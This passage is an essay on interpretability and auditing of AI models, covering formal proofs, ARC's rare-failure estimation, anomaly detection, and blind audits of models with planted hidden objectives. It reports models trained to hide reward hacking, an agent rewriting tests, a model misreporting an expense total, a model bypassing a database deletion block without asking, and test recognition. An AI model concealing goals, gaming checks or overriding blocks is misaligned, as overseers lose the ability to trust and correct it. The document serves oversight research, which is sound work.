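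The network contains more than the integral. The average of the two angles is shorter when a and b are far apart on the circle, so the MLP's main signal should almost disappear for some pairs. A formula that includes this weakening accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, while one without it accounted for 98 per cent. The formula without it fits better because most units also carry a weaker signal at twice the main frequency, which compensates where the main signal fades.

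Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks. In 100 of them, every unit used the same main frequency for its input and output, as the explanation requires, and the method gave a useful limit in nearly all the cases they then checked.

### Proofs generated from crosscoders

All of these proofs required people to study one kind of network and write an argument by hand, which is impractical for a language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a procedure that would work for any model with a crosscoder. A *crosscoder* is like a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs the activations of several layers from a single list of active features. The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model that writes simple stories and has four blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP. The crosscoder had 1,536 features.

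The proof follows the gap between the model's real activations and the crosscoder's reconstruction of them. If ε(l) is the limit on this gap after layer l, then

ε(l) = K × ε(l − 1) + new error at layer l.

K is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can multiply the distance between two inputs. The new error is what the layer would add even if the previous reconstruction were perfect. It is measured as the distance between the layer's output on the previous reconstruction and the crosscoder's reconstruction of the next activations. Adding the distance between the final reconstruction and the correct output completes the bound on the model's error.

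As with π, we don't have to trust the choice of features, because the proof measures how well they reconstruct the activations. But it measures this on the texts in a dataset, so even a complete proof would cover only those texts.

Multiplying by K is a serious problem because the effect compounds across layers. Suppose that K is 2 in each of twelve layers and the first reconstruction is off by 0.001. The limit on that error doubles twelve times, to 4.096. If each layer also adds a new error of 0.001, the total limit is 8.191, compared with 0.013 if K were 1. The real errors might never grow this much, since K measures how much a layer stretches its input in the direction it stretches most, and an actual error may point in another direction. But the proof has to allow for the worst case.

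Most of the paper concerns the new error in the MLPs. If two active features contribute 3 and −2 to a unit, the unit outputs ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, but the first feature alone would give 3. The proof keeps the largest contribution to each unit and counts the total size of the others as possible error, which is 2 in this case. This needs far less computation than examining every combination of features, but it works well only if one feature dominates. In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest contribution made up, on average, just 30 per cent of the total size of the contributions to a unit.

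The researchers did not complete a proof for the whole model. They had only partly analysed attention and had not analysed layer normalisation, which rescales the activations. They report non-vacuous bounds for individual MLPs, but expect any whole-model bound from current crosscoders to be vacuous.

They then trained crosscoders with an *interaction penalty*, which discourages all contributions to a unit except the largest. The largest contribution's share rose from 30 to 60 per cent with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. A stronger penalty raised the share to 92 per cent but also increased the reconstruction error by 25 per cent. Language models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to a billion weights, showed a similar trade-off.

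To test whether the largest contributions were enough to preserve performance, the researchers removed all the others in the second MLP. With an ordinary crosscoder, this kept 10 per cent of the performance that the full reconstruction had recovered. With a moderate penalty, it kept 63 per cent. A penalty five times as strong halved the performance of the full reconstruction. Reconstruction was also much worse deeper in the model. On a scale where 1 means no loss of performance, ordinary crosscoders scored above 0.9 at the first MLP and 0.13 at the last. The penalty therefore reduces one source of error in the proof, but the crosscoder describes the deepest MLP poorly even without the penalty.

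The penalty also assumes that a network can work with one feature per unit. When the researchers tried it on a modular-addition transformer, the reconstruction broke down once the largest share passed 60 per cent. Units in that network must combine a sine and a cosine.

### Circuits that provably match the network

Interpretability researchers often look for a *circuit*, a small part of a network that is responsible for some behaviour. They usually test a candidate on sample inputs by ablation, which means fixing all activations outside the circuit, for example at zero. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces this sample testing with proofs from α,β-CROWN, a solver of the kind used to check robustness.

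Their main guarantee is that the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the whole network's output for every input within a chosen distance of any of a set of example inputs. To prove this, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and use the solver to bound the difference between the two outputs.

Under a separate guarantee, the activations outside the circuit can vary, since a fixed value such as zero may never occur in normal use. On the example inputs themselves, the circuit's output must stay within δ of the network's normal output for any values those activations would have on some input in a chosen region. Hadad and colleagues can also check both guarantees together.

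The whole network would pass these tests as a circuit of itself, so the circuit also has to be small. A simple search removes one component at a time and keeps each removal that passes the solver's check. Repeating this until no single removal works can take a number of solver calls that grows with the square of the number of components, and may still miss a smaller circuit. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two on-off inputs and should output the second. Its components include one that copies the second input and two that copy the first, and the network combines their outputs so that two identical ones cancel out. These three components form a correct circuit, and removing any one of them breaks it. But removing both copies of the first input leaves a single component that is still a correct circuit.

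The experiments used image-recognition models that are standard in verification research, so the usual limits on what solvers can handle apply, and the joined network is larger than the original. Hadad and colleagues report that circuits found by sampling could stop matching the network after even tiny changes to the input, whereas their own circuits came with proofs that they would keep matching it within the chosen regions.

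These proofs do not show that the network's answers are right, because a circuit can reproduce the network's mistakes exactly. They also don't explain what the circuit computes or cover images outside the chosen regions, which are no wider than the solver can handle. Even within those regions, the circuit is guaranteed to give the same answer as the network only where the network's highest score leads the next by more than 2δ.

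If someone also proved that the circuit gives the right answer by a margin of more than 2δ, the reasoning that Wu and colleagues used with M and L would give a proof for the whole network. But the solver has to analyse the whole network just to show that the circuit matches it, so for a single property it would usually be simpler to check the network directly.

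## Estimating rare failures from the weights without a proof

Because worst-case errors compound so quickly in deep networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to reason about failures without requiring a guarantee. Its researchers try to estimate from a network's weights how often it will fail, and accept that a later argument may overturn the estimate. They start from the rule that if we have estimates for two events and know nothing about how they are related, we treat them as independent until we find a reason not to. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) trace this rule to everyday practice in number theory in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*.

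### One failure in a million

Suppose a network fails only when two internal events, A and B, happen on the same input, and each happens on one input in a thousand. Under the presumption of independence, the estimated failure rate is the product of the two rates, or one in a million.

Sampling would take about a million runs to find one such failure, and three million runs without a failure to support a claim that the rate is below one in a million. Estimating the rates of A and B separately takes far fewer runs. In 100,000 runs, each should occur about 100 times, which is enough to estimate its rate to within about 10 per cent. The same runs have only a one in ten chance of including a failure.

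The two rates alone prove only that the failure rate is between zero and one in a thousand, since failures can't be more common than A. Proving a rate of one in a million would require ruling out every possible connection between A and B.

Now suppose a researcher studies the weights and finds that a rare character in the input causes both events, so they always happen together. The true failure rate is one in a thousand, and the researcher raises the estimate a thousandfold. The earlier estimate was dangerously low, and nothing in the calculation indicated the error. A sound verifier cannot make this mistake, but ARC gives up soundness.

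Much weaker connections matter too. If ρ is the correlation between A and B (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always coincide), the failure rate is

0.000001 + 0.000999ρ,

so a correlation of just 0.001 doubles it. Detecting a correlation that small by sampling takes at least a million runs, about as many as waiting for the failure itself. The evidence that A and B are independent therefore has to come from the structure of the network.

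### Arguments that can be overturned

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the rule with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. A random number up to N is prime with probability of roughly 1/ln N, so under the presumption of independence there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs, or 5,200 for N = 1,000,000. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other corrections lower the estimate, but together the corrections raise it to about 6,900. The true count is 8,169, and most of the remaining gap is because smaller numbers are prime more often than numbers near a million.

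The only neighbouring numbers that are both prime are 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. But for x and x + 1, the same rule also predicts 5,200 pairs of primes below a million and, with probability 1, infinitely many in all. Christiano and colleagues conclude that these probabilities account only for chance, and not for the risk that somebody will later notice a connection.

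Christiano and colleagues would like a program, called a *heuristic estimator*, that can estimate any formally defined quantity this way. It would take a claim and any number of arguments and always give a best guess, whereas a proof checker takes a claim and a proof and gives no verdict if the proof is invalid. They list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and an irrelevant argument should not change its estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six.

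Even a good estimator's estimates would not improve with every argument. If A and B have two hidden connections that cancel out, an argument that reveals only one connection moves the estimate away from the truth. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores the further requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

### Rare tokens from small transformers

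Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the idea on transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often each model would rank a particular token first, using tokens for which the true rate was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The inputs were eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, with each token drawn independently. They measured the true rates by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, and limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

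Two of the four methods used *importance sampling*, which draws inputs likely to produce the rare token more often and then corrects for the oversampling. If a method draws an input a thousand times as often as it normally occurs, a hit on that input counts as a thousandth of a hit. The other two methods extrapolated from the model's activations. The better of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are independent. It can then pair every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

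Importance sampling won. Quadratic Logit Decomposition came next, and the simplest method, which fits a normal curve, did barely better than plain sampling.

Wu and Hilton still saw a reason to pursue the approach that did worse, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. SHA-256, a cryptographic function, scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the output as random gives that output a probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶. A model that misbehaves only when it reads a secret password would pose the same problem for a search.

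*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) retested the methods and made their ranking less clear. Importance sampling often estimated zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which an overseer would not have in practice. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens, because it presumes that uncorrelated parts are independent, which they need not be. It beat Parulekar and Liu's own method when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, but their method did as well or better when the scoring treated both kinds of error alike. Overestimating a danger is usually safer than underestimating it, but no theorem guarantees that the presumption of independence will lead to overestimates for other models.

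### Beating sampling on random networks

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set itself a more precise goal, which its *Competing with sampling* calls the *matching sampling principle*. The principle is a conjecture that, for any network design, some program can estimate the network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. The program may use a short explanation of the network's structure. It must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not defined formally. Roughly, this means that the estimate can't depend on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

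Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs, a rough argument from its weights predicts an average output of 0, and it outputs 1 on all hundred inputs anyone has tried. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ, because it keeps the predicted average of 0 for the untested inputs unless someone supplies a structural reason why they also produce 1. Someone has to supply that reason even if the network does always output 1. This requirement makes sense for a model that may behave differently when it detects a test, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program.

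ARC has reached the goal for untrained MLPs with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that never runs the network on an input. For example, if the total input to a single ReLU unit follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a formula gives the unit's average output exactly, as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from ten thousand random samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

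For a whole network, the method calculates the averages, variances and correlations of each layer's activations from those of the layer before. With more compute, it also tracks higher-order *cumulants*, which measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution. In a wide network with random weights, these departures are small, so the calculation can ignore most of them.

Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε in a network with n units per layer. The best version of ARC's method takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is no larger than about 1/n and the number of layers is fixed. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved this for polynomial activation functions and ran their experiments mainly on ReLU networks. With 256 units per layer, their method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers (those between input and output) and 10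 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

The advantage was greater for rare events. In one test, the output was 1 if the last unit's total exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. With as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30 per cent. That many samples would almost always have included no such event. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the method often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC has made no serious effort to optimise its code.

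None of this carries over to trained networks. The method drops most high-order correlations, but training can make particular ones important. A hidden trigger that needs several conditions at once would be one such correlation. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. The inductive step would update an explanation of the network after every step of training, and ARC expects this to be much harder. By the end of 2025, ARC had made only partial progress on networks with one wide hidden layer and a trained output layer.

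### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Estimating how often a network fails requires a test for failure, but some failures look like successes. Suppose a coding agent reports that its program passes every test. On the tasks its overseers have checked, the program works, but on a new task the agent has rewritten the tests. The report looks the same in both cases, although the agent produced it in a different way.

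*Mechanistic anomaly detection* would flag the second report. The overseer obtains an explanation of the model's behaviour on a trusted set of examples, then checks whether the same explanation accounts for each new output. This would work even if the overseer could not recognise the cheating from the output.

The overseer has to assume that the trusted examples contain no cheating, since otherwise cheating would count as normal. The explanation must also be detailed enough to separate the two mechanisms, but not so detailed that every unfamiliar task looks anomalous. Every input activates a network slightly differently, so someone has to define which differences count as different reasons. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside for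 now.

Other researchers have built narrower detectors that need no explanation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures how far trusted examples account for a new output, by looking at which changes to the weights would affect each. The main tests used *backdoors*, hidden triggers that researchers plant in a model to switch on unwanted behaviour. In language models, the detector ranked a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one at least 98 per cent of the time. This is a strong result, but unlike researchers who plant a backdoor, an overseer looking for unknown faults doesn't know which examples are clean.

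### Missed correlations and unchecked explanations

ARC does not claim that its estimates are always right. It answers the problem of missed correlations with the *no-coincidence principle*, which holds that any sufficiently surprising pattern has a structural explanation. If A and B coincide a thousand times as often as the presumption predicts, there should be an argument that shows why, and giving the estimator that argument will correct the estimate. But someone has to find the argument before an overseer can use it.

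Finding a network's structure in its finished weights may be impossible. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be rewritten so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs, and the same could be true of a network's weights. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it forms.

The overseer would then have to trust that record. In the proofs about permutation networks, a false explanation could only lower the certified accuracy. ARC's principle does not require the estimator to check its explanation, so a false one could make a dangerous network look safe. ARC argues that checking is unnecessary if the procedure that writes the explanations is accurate on average over training runs. It also argues that some true explanations have no short proof, such as the explanation that a network was the unluckiest of a huge number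 of random candidates. These points are reasonable, but relying on the procedure adds it and its access to the real training process to the trusted base, and nobody has yet built such a procedure for networks of practical interest.

The overseer also needs a description of the inputs, which ARC is willing to learn from samples. ARC argues that training may have shaped the model to fool people, but nothing has shaped ordinary inputs to do so, such as how often users ask for help with homework. This argument is persuasive for ordinary users but not for attackers, who choose inputs to cause failures.

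The lack of any demonstration at scale is a harder objection to answer. AIcrowd's *Problem setup*, for a public contest to improve ARC's estimators, includes in its reading list an ARC collection of "uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters". The networks that pick the largest of four numbers have more than five times as many parameters. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of identifying structure and giving it to an estimator, and says continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

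In the 2026 essay *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director says it is very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation. He thinks there is a less than 50 per cent chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

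## Auditing a language model for a hidden objective

The proofs and estimates described so far work only on untrained networks or on networks far smaller than current language models. Developers still have to decide whether to release their largest models, so they *audit* them. Investigators question the model, search for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and sometimes examine its activations, looking for anything its developers did not intend. An audit can produce strong evidence that a model has a fault, but showing that it has none is much harder.

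### Blind audits

Researchers test auditors by giving them a model with a planted fault and not telling them what the fault is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues used a model they had trained for *reward hacking*, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They had also trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

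That result came from a single model, and people who have learned the answer cannot repeat the test. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with hidden behaviours. They also used a language model instead of human teams to do the auditing, because it can start each investigation with no memory of the last. Others had already done this with Marks and colleagues' model.

The team trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 behaviours. One copy always flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. For each behaviour, some copies learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the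 assistant had behaved this way.

The trained models often confessed when asked, so the team trained them not to. An automated attacker collected prompts that drew out confessions, and a second program rewrote the answers to remove the confessions. In the weaker version of this training, the model learned to imitate the rewritten answers. In the stronger version, it also learned to avoid the original confessions. The team instilled each of 14 behaviours in two ways and concealed it in two ways, which produced 56 models.

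The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated for 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right. The team ran the investigator 16 times on each target with each of 13 sets of tools.

Without the tools, the investigator could only chat with the target and change its standing instructions. Three of the tools get text from the target in less usual ways. *Prefilling* supplies the first words of its answer. *User sampling*, which Marks and colleagues introduced, makes it write the user's next message instead of its own. *Text completion* gives it raw text to continue, outside any conversation. A model that has learned to hide something when it answers as an assistant may reveal it in these formats.

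| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

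The first three tools helped only when another model wrote a varied batch of prompts for them. Without those prompts, the investigator never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

### What the activations added

Five of the tools used the target's activations, and on average they did worse than the best text-only tools. They raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. They lowered the success rate by more than three points on models with the stronger concealment training. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

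Interpretability tools helped in some cases. One model was trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. In one version of this model, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed active features labelled as related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. But the investigator also found the behaviour in 15 runs with text completion and in 15 with prefilling, both using a helper model.

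In another case, the investigator missed the behaviour despite having a correct clue. The target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected answers to the tests. The autoencoder showed a feature labelled as the input and output format of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but never gave the target an impossible problem.

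These failures partly reflect a weak investigator, and a stronger one would probably make better use of the same clues. But the targets may also be unusually easy to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this kind of narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, while a fault that arose in ordinary training might be more spread out. Text alone is not always enough, either. In a separate game they describe, auditors who could only question the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

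The hardest targets were those trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training. The investigator succeeded on them in 22.2 per cent of runs, averaged over all the tools, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. Her audit would find it with probability s and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden behaviour falls to

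0.1(1 − s) / (0.1(1 − s) + 0.9).

With s at 86.6 per cent, the rate for text completion with a helper on the easiest targets, the result is 1.5 per cent. With s at 22.2 per cent, it is 8.0 per cent, so she has learned very little from the audit. She can't choose between these figures without knowing how the fault would have arisen, and she doesn't know whether there is one. The assumption about false alarms is also generous. All 56 models had a fault to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an investigator would report one in a model that had none.

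### Turning activations into words

Two newer tools describe activations in words without relying on a set of labelled features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models together. The first receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The second tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the reproduction is close to the original.

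This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. They also found that the descriptions revealed facts about users, such as their occupation, that a reader could infer from the conversation. In an automated test with a deliberately misaligned model, investigators using this tool did better than those using the comparison tools, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

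The other tool is the *Jacobian lens*, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in July 2026. It measures how a small change to an activation in the middle of the model would change the words that the model produces, now or later in the text. The effect depends on the context, so the researchers average it over positions in a thousand sample prompts. The result for each layer is a table of numbers, J. To read an activation h from that layer, they calculate

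softmax(W norm(Jh)),

where norm rescales the numbers and W is the model's own table for turning its final activations into word scores. The words with the highest scores are the ones that the activation, on average, disposes the model to use.

Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on a model trained to exploit biases in the programs that score answers during training, an objective like the one in Marks and colleagues' audit. The readings included the words "reward" and "bias". For a model disposed to write malicious code, they included "secretly" and "trick". These results are striking, but both models had planted faults, and someone who already knows the fault can more easily pick the revealing words out of a long list.

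### Internal evidence in system cards

A *system card* is a developer's report on the tests it ran on a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, includes a section on the model's activations. Anthropic examined them because a clever enough model could mislead its testers, including in its written reasoning. In a test described in the same card, the UK AI Security Institute compared models' reasoning with their outputs. The two conflicted in 1.6 per cent of cases for Opus 5 and 15.6 per cent for an earlier model, Mythos 5.

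Anthropic started with transcripts that its monitoring programs had flagged as concerning. A Claude model read the paired-model method's descriptions of the activations and looked for places where they conflicted with the written reasoning or contained information missing from the output. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the result. The largest groups included signs that the model treated a task as a graded test, internally represented an action as destructive or out of scope while taking it, and internally represented facts as invented while stating them.

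In one example, the model checking expenses found that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and mention the overlap. At that point, the descriptions of its activations included "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. Its final answer gave the inflated total without mentioning the overlap.

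In another case, a policy block stopped the model from deleting rows from a company's live database. The model considered handing the task back to the user, then used a workaround without asking. Descriptions of its activations just before this step suggested that it believed the user had approved the workaround, but nothing in the transcript showed such approval. Anthropic also found the phrase "self-preservation" in descriptions of the model's activations while it was writing notes for its future sessions. Anthropic did not consider this a concern in itself, partly because the wording was descriptive and did not express a wish to survive.

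In the first two cases, an attentive reader could have seen the fault in the transcript, where the total was wrong and the deletion went ahead despite the block. The activations suggested why the model did this, which is useful to a developer who wants to correct the behaviour but is weaker evidence that the method would find a fault that doesn't show in the output. Because the transcripts were already suspicious, the findings also can't show how common these patterns are in ordinary use. Most of the activations came from an early version of the model, not the one Anthropic released.

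Other recent cards report similar findings. In June 2026, Anthropic said its interpretability analyses indicated that Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive while it carried them out.

Anthropic judged the alignment risk from Opus 5 to be "very low" and did not mention the activations when it summarised its reasons. It argued that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as very low risk, that tests had shown no new concerning properties, and that the model's ability to act covertly gave no reason for less confidence. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low", one level higher. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so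 the evidence that changed its judgement was behavioural.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the argument behind that judgement as eight main claims. The third is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. Anthropic supports it with its experience of earlier models and of training processes designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. The activation readings in the Opus 5 card are one part of such an assessment. Other claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that safeguards would probably limit the harm.

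An error in the readings would therefore weaken one support for one claim, but some other errors would do more damage. Anthropic says in the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would weaken both the alignment assessment and the tests of covert capability.

The main public evidence that Opus 5.5 behaves well again comes from its outputs. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores so far on an automated audit over thousands of simulated scenarios, which Anthropic describes as its most comprehensive alignment test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, also tested Opus 5.5 before release, but it examined whether the model would speed up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment.

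### What the auditor has to trust

How much an auditor has to trust depends on what she concludes. In the case of AI regulation, the investigator used a feature's label to decide where to look, and the target's answers then confirmed the bias. If the label had been wrong, the investigator would have wasted some questions. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in the activations and pronounces the model safe has no such confirmation. Her conclusion depends on the labels, the data behind each tool, any models that helped her, and the assumption that the tools would have revealed everything that matters.

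A feature's label can easily go beyond the evidence for it. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods that Anthropic used on its Mythos Preview model, lists sparse-autoencoder features with names such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". A feature that is active in passages about guilt may encode guilt, wrongdoing in general, or the style of confessional writing. Whoever labels the feature has to choose among these, and the choice could change how an auditor interprets it.

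A linear probe's meaning depends on the examples used to train it, although the probe seems safer because its designer decides in advance what it should detect. Suppose that a model's activations contain a number L, which is 1 when the model is lying and 0 otherwise, and a number R, which is 1 when it is playing a role and 0 otherwise. If every lie among the examples is part of a role-play and no honest answer is, then L and R are equal in every example. The probes 0.9L + 0.1R and 0.1L + 0.9R both give 1 for every lie and 0 for every honest answer. For a lie outside any role-play, the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. The second would therefore miss the lies that matter most, but the examples provide no reason to prefer the first.

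The "honesty" direction in the table above had a similar problem. Sheshadri and colleagues calculated it from pairs of honest and dishonest answers, then added it to the targets' activations, but this did not reliably make the targets tell the truth. They often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort on false leads.

Tools that are themselves language models bring a further risk. Both models in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method start as copies of the model under examination, so they may inherit its blind spots. Accurately reproducing an activation also shows only that the description carries information about it. The two models could in principle learn a code in which "the grader is lenient" stands for something unrelated to graders, and still reproduce the activation just as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check their case studies with other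 interpretability methods and by varying the prompt, which is especially useful because it tests a reading against the model's behaviour.

In the Opus 5 audit, Claude models also carried out the investigation and sorted the findings, and a Claude model reviewed the alignment assessment as a whole, so a blind spot they share could affect all of these steps. The human review at the end helps, but what the reviewers see depends on how the earlier stages filtered the findings.

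Finally, every tool misses something. The Jacobian lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Its averaging could also hide an activation that pushes the model towards a word in some contexts and away from it in others. Gurnee and colleagues found that most of a model's features lie outside the part that the lens describes. When they suppress that part, the model can still write fluently but struggles with more complex reasoning. This suggests that elaborate scheming would probably show up in the part the lens covers, though a simple bad habit might not need that part.

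### Incompatible explanations

Even a perfect measurement of an activation may support more than one reading. Suppose that an activation consists of just two numbers, and that a tool has three directions for describing it: (1, 0) for "test", (0, 1) for "story" and (1, 1) for "fake". The activation (2, 1) is then equal to

fake + test,

and also to

2 × test + story.

Both descriptions are exact and use two directions. One auditor would report that the model considers the situation fake, and the other would not.

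The Jacobian lens has this problem because it has a direction for every token in the vocabulary, many more than the number of values in an activation. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that an activation can be broken down into these directions in more than one way. They allow only combinations of a few directions with no negative amounts, but the example also satisfies that restriction. They call their limit on the number of directions somewhat arbitrary.

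Explanations of whole mechanisms are just as open to error, as the rival accounts of the permutation networks showed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite several further studies in which plausible explanations turned out to be incomplete or to describe nothing inside the model. They recommend judging an explanation partly by how well it predicts data nobody had seen when it was written, and by whether a small change to it would make it fail. These tests count against explanations that their authors could adjust to fit any result.

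An auditor could test the reading in the expense example this way. If the model left out the overlap because it expected a lenient grader, telling it that a strict grader would look for overlaps should change its answer. If the answer stayed the same, the reading would be wrong or would describe something that didn't affect the decision.

As a control, an auditor can also run the same tool on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the features it finds there are as easy to label as those from a trained model, easy labelling is not evidence that the tool has found what the model learned. A closer control for the Opus 5 readings would be to give the same investigator ordinary transcripts that no monitor had flagged. If talk of lenient graders appeared just as often with those transcripts, it would do little to explain the flagged behaviour.

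### Whether inspection can give assurance

Neel Nanda, who helped propose the first explanation of the permutation networks, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deception. The benchmark results so far support his view. The tools that read activations failed on most of the planted behaviours and did worst on the models with the most training in concealment. A capable model with reasons to hide something would presumably be even harder to audit.

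An overseer may not need any single method to be reliable. Suppose that questioning misses half of all faults and a tool for reading activations misses 80 per cent. If they miss faults independently, using both misses only 40 per cent. If the tool finds only faults that questioning would have found, the figure stays at 50 per cent. So the value of internal evidence depends on whether it reveals faults that the overseer's other evidence misses.

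Some evidence suggests that auditing tools differ in this way. With transcripts from Petri, Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator found a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 by chatting alone. But it found excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with the transcripts, compared with 60 by chatting alone. Although the investigator could still chat when it had the transcripts, it did slightly worse overall than by chatting alone, because it relied on the transcripts too much and asked fewer questions of its own.

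Reading activations has a clear advantage over more questioning because it may reveal that a model has recognised a test when its output gives no sign of this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such cases while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. During alignment tests, Gurnee and colleagues sometimes saw "fake" or "fictional" in their readings of the activations, and removing those representations could lead the model to behave maliciously when it had not done so before. This evidence is not conclusive, because altering activations can also create behaviour that the normal model would never show, such as the false confessions under "honesty" steering. Still, a developer who saw this result would have good reason to delay a release.

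I think this is the best case for using internal evidence now. Such evidence can give an overseer a reason to distrust a good test result and suggest what to test next. A clean reading supports much less, because nobody has measured how often these tools miss faults that weren't planted.

A more ambitious reply is that today's tools fail because they are shallow, and that researchers should aim to reverse-engineer models completely enough to predict their behavior in situations nobody can simulate. On one version of this view, the tools should rely on machine learning as little as possible. Simple, trusted algorithms should both extract information from the network and interpret it. A learned system could take part only after someone had made it transparent and verified it in the same way. Developers could also train models to be easier to inspect, and a simple mathematical tool would help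 define what to train for.

By this standard, the Jacobian lens is better than a pair of language models. It is a fixed calculation that anyone can repeat, and it contains no second learned system that might share the first one's errors. However, it produces lists of single words, which somebody still has to interpret, whereas the paired models produce sentences.

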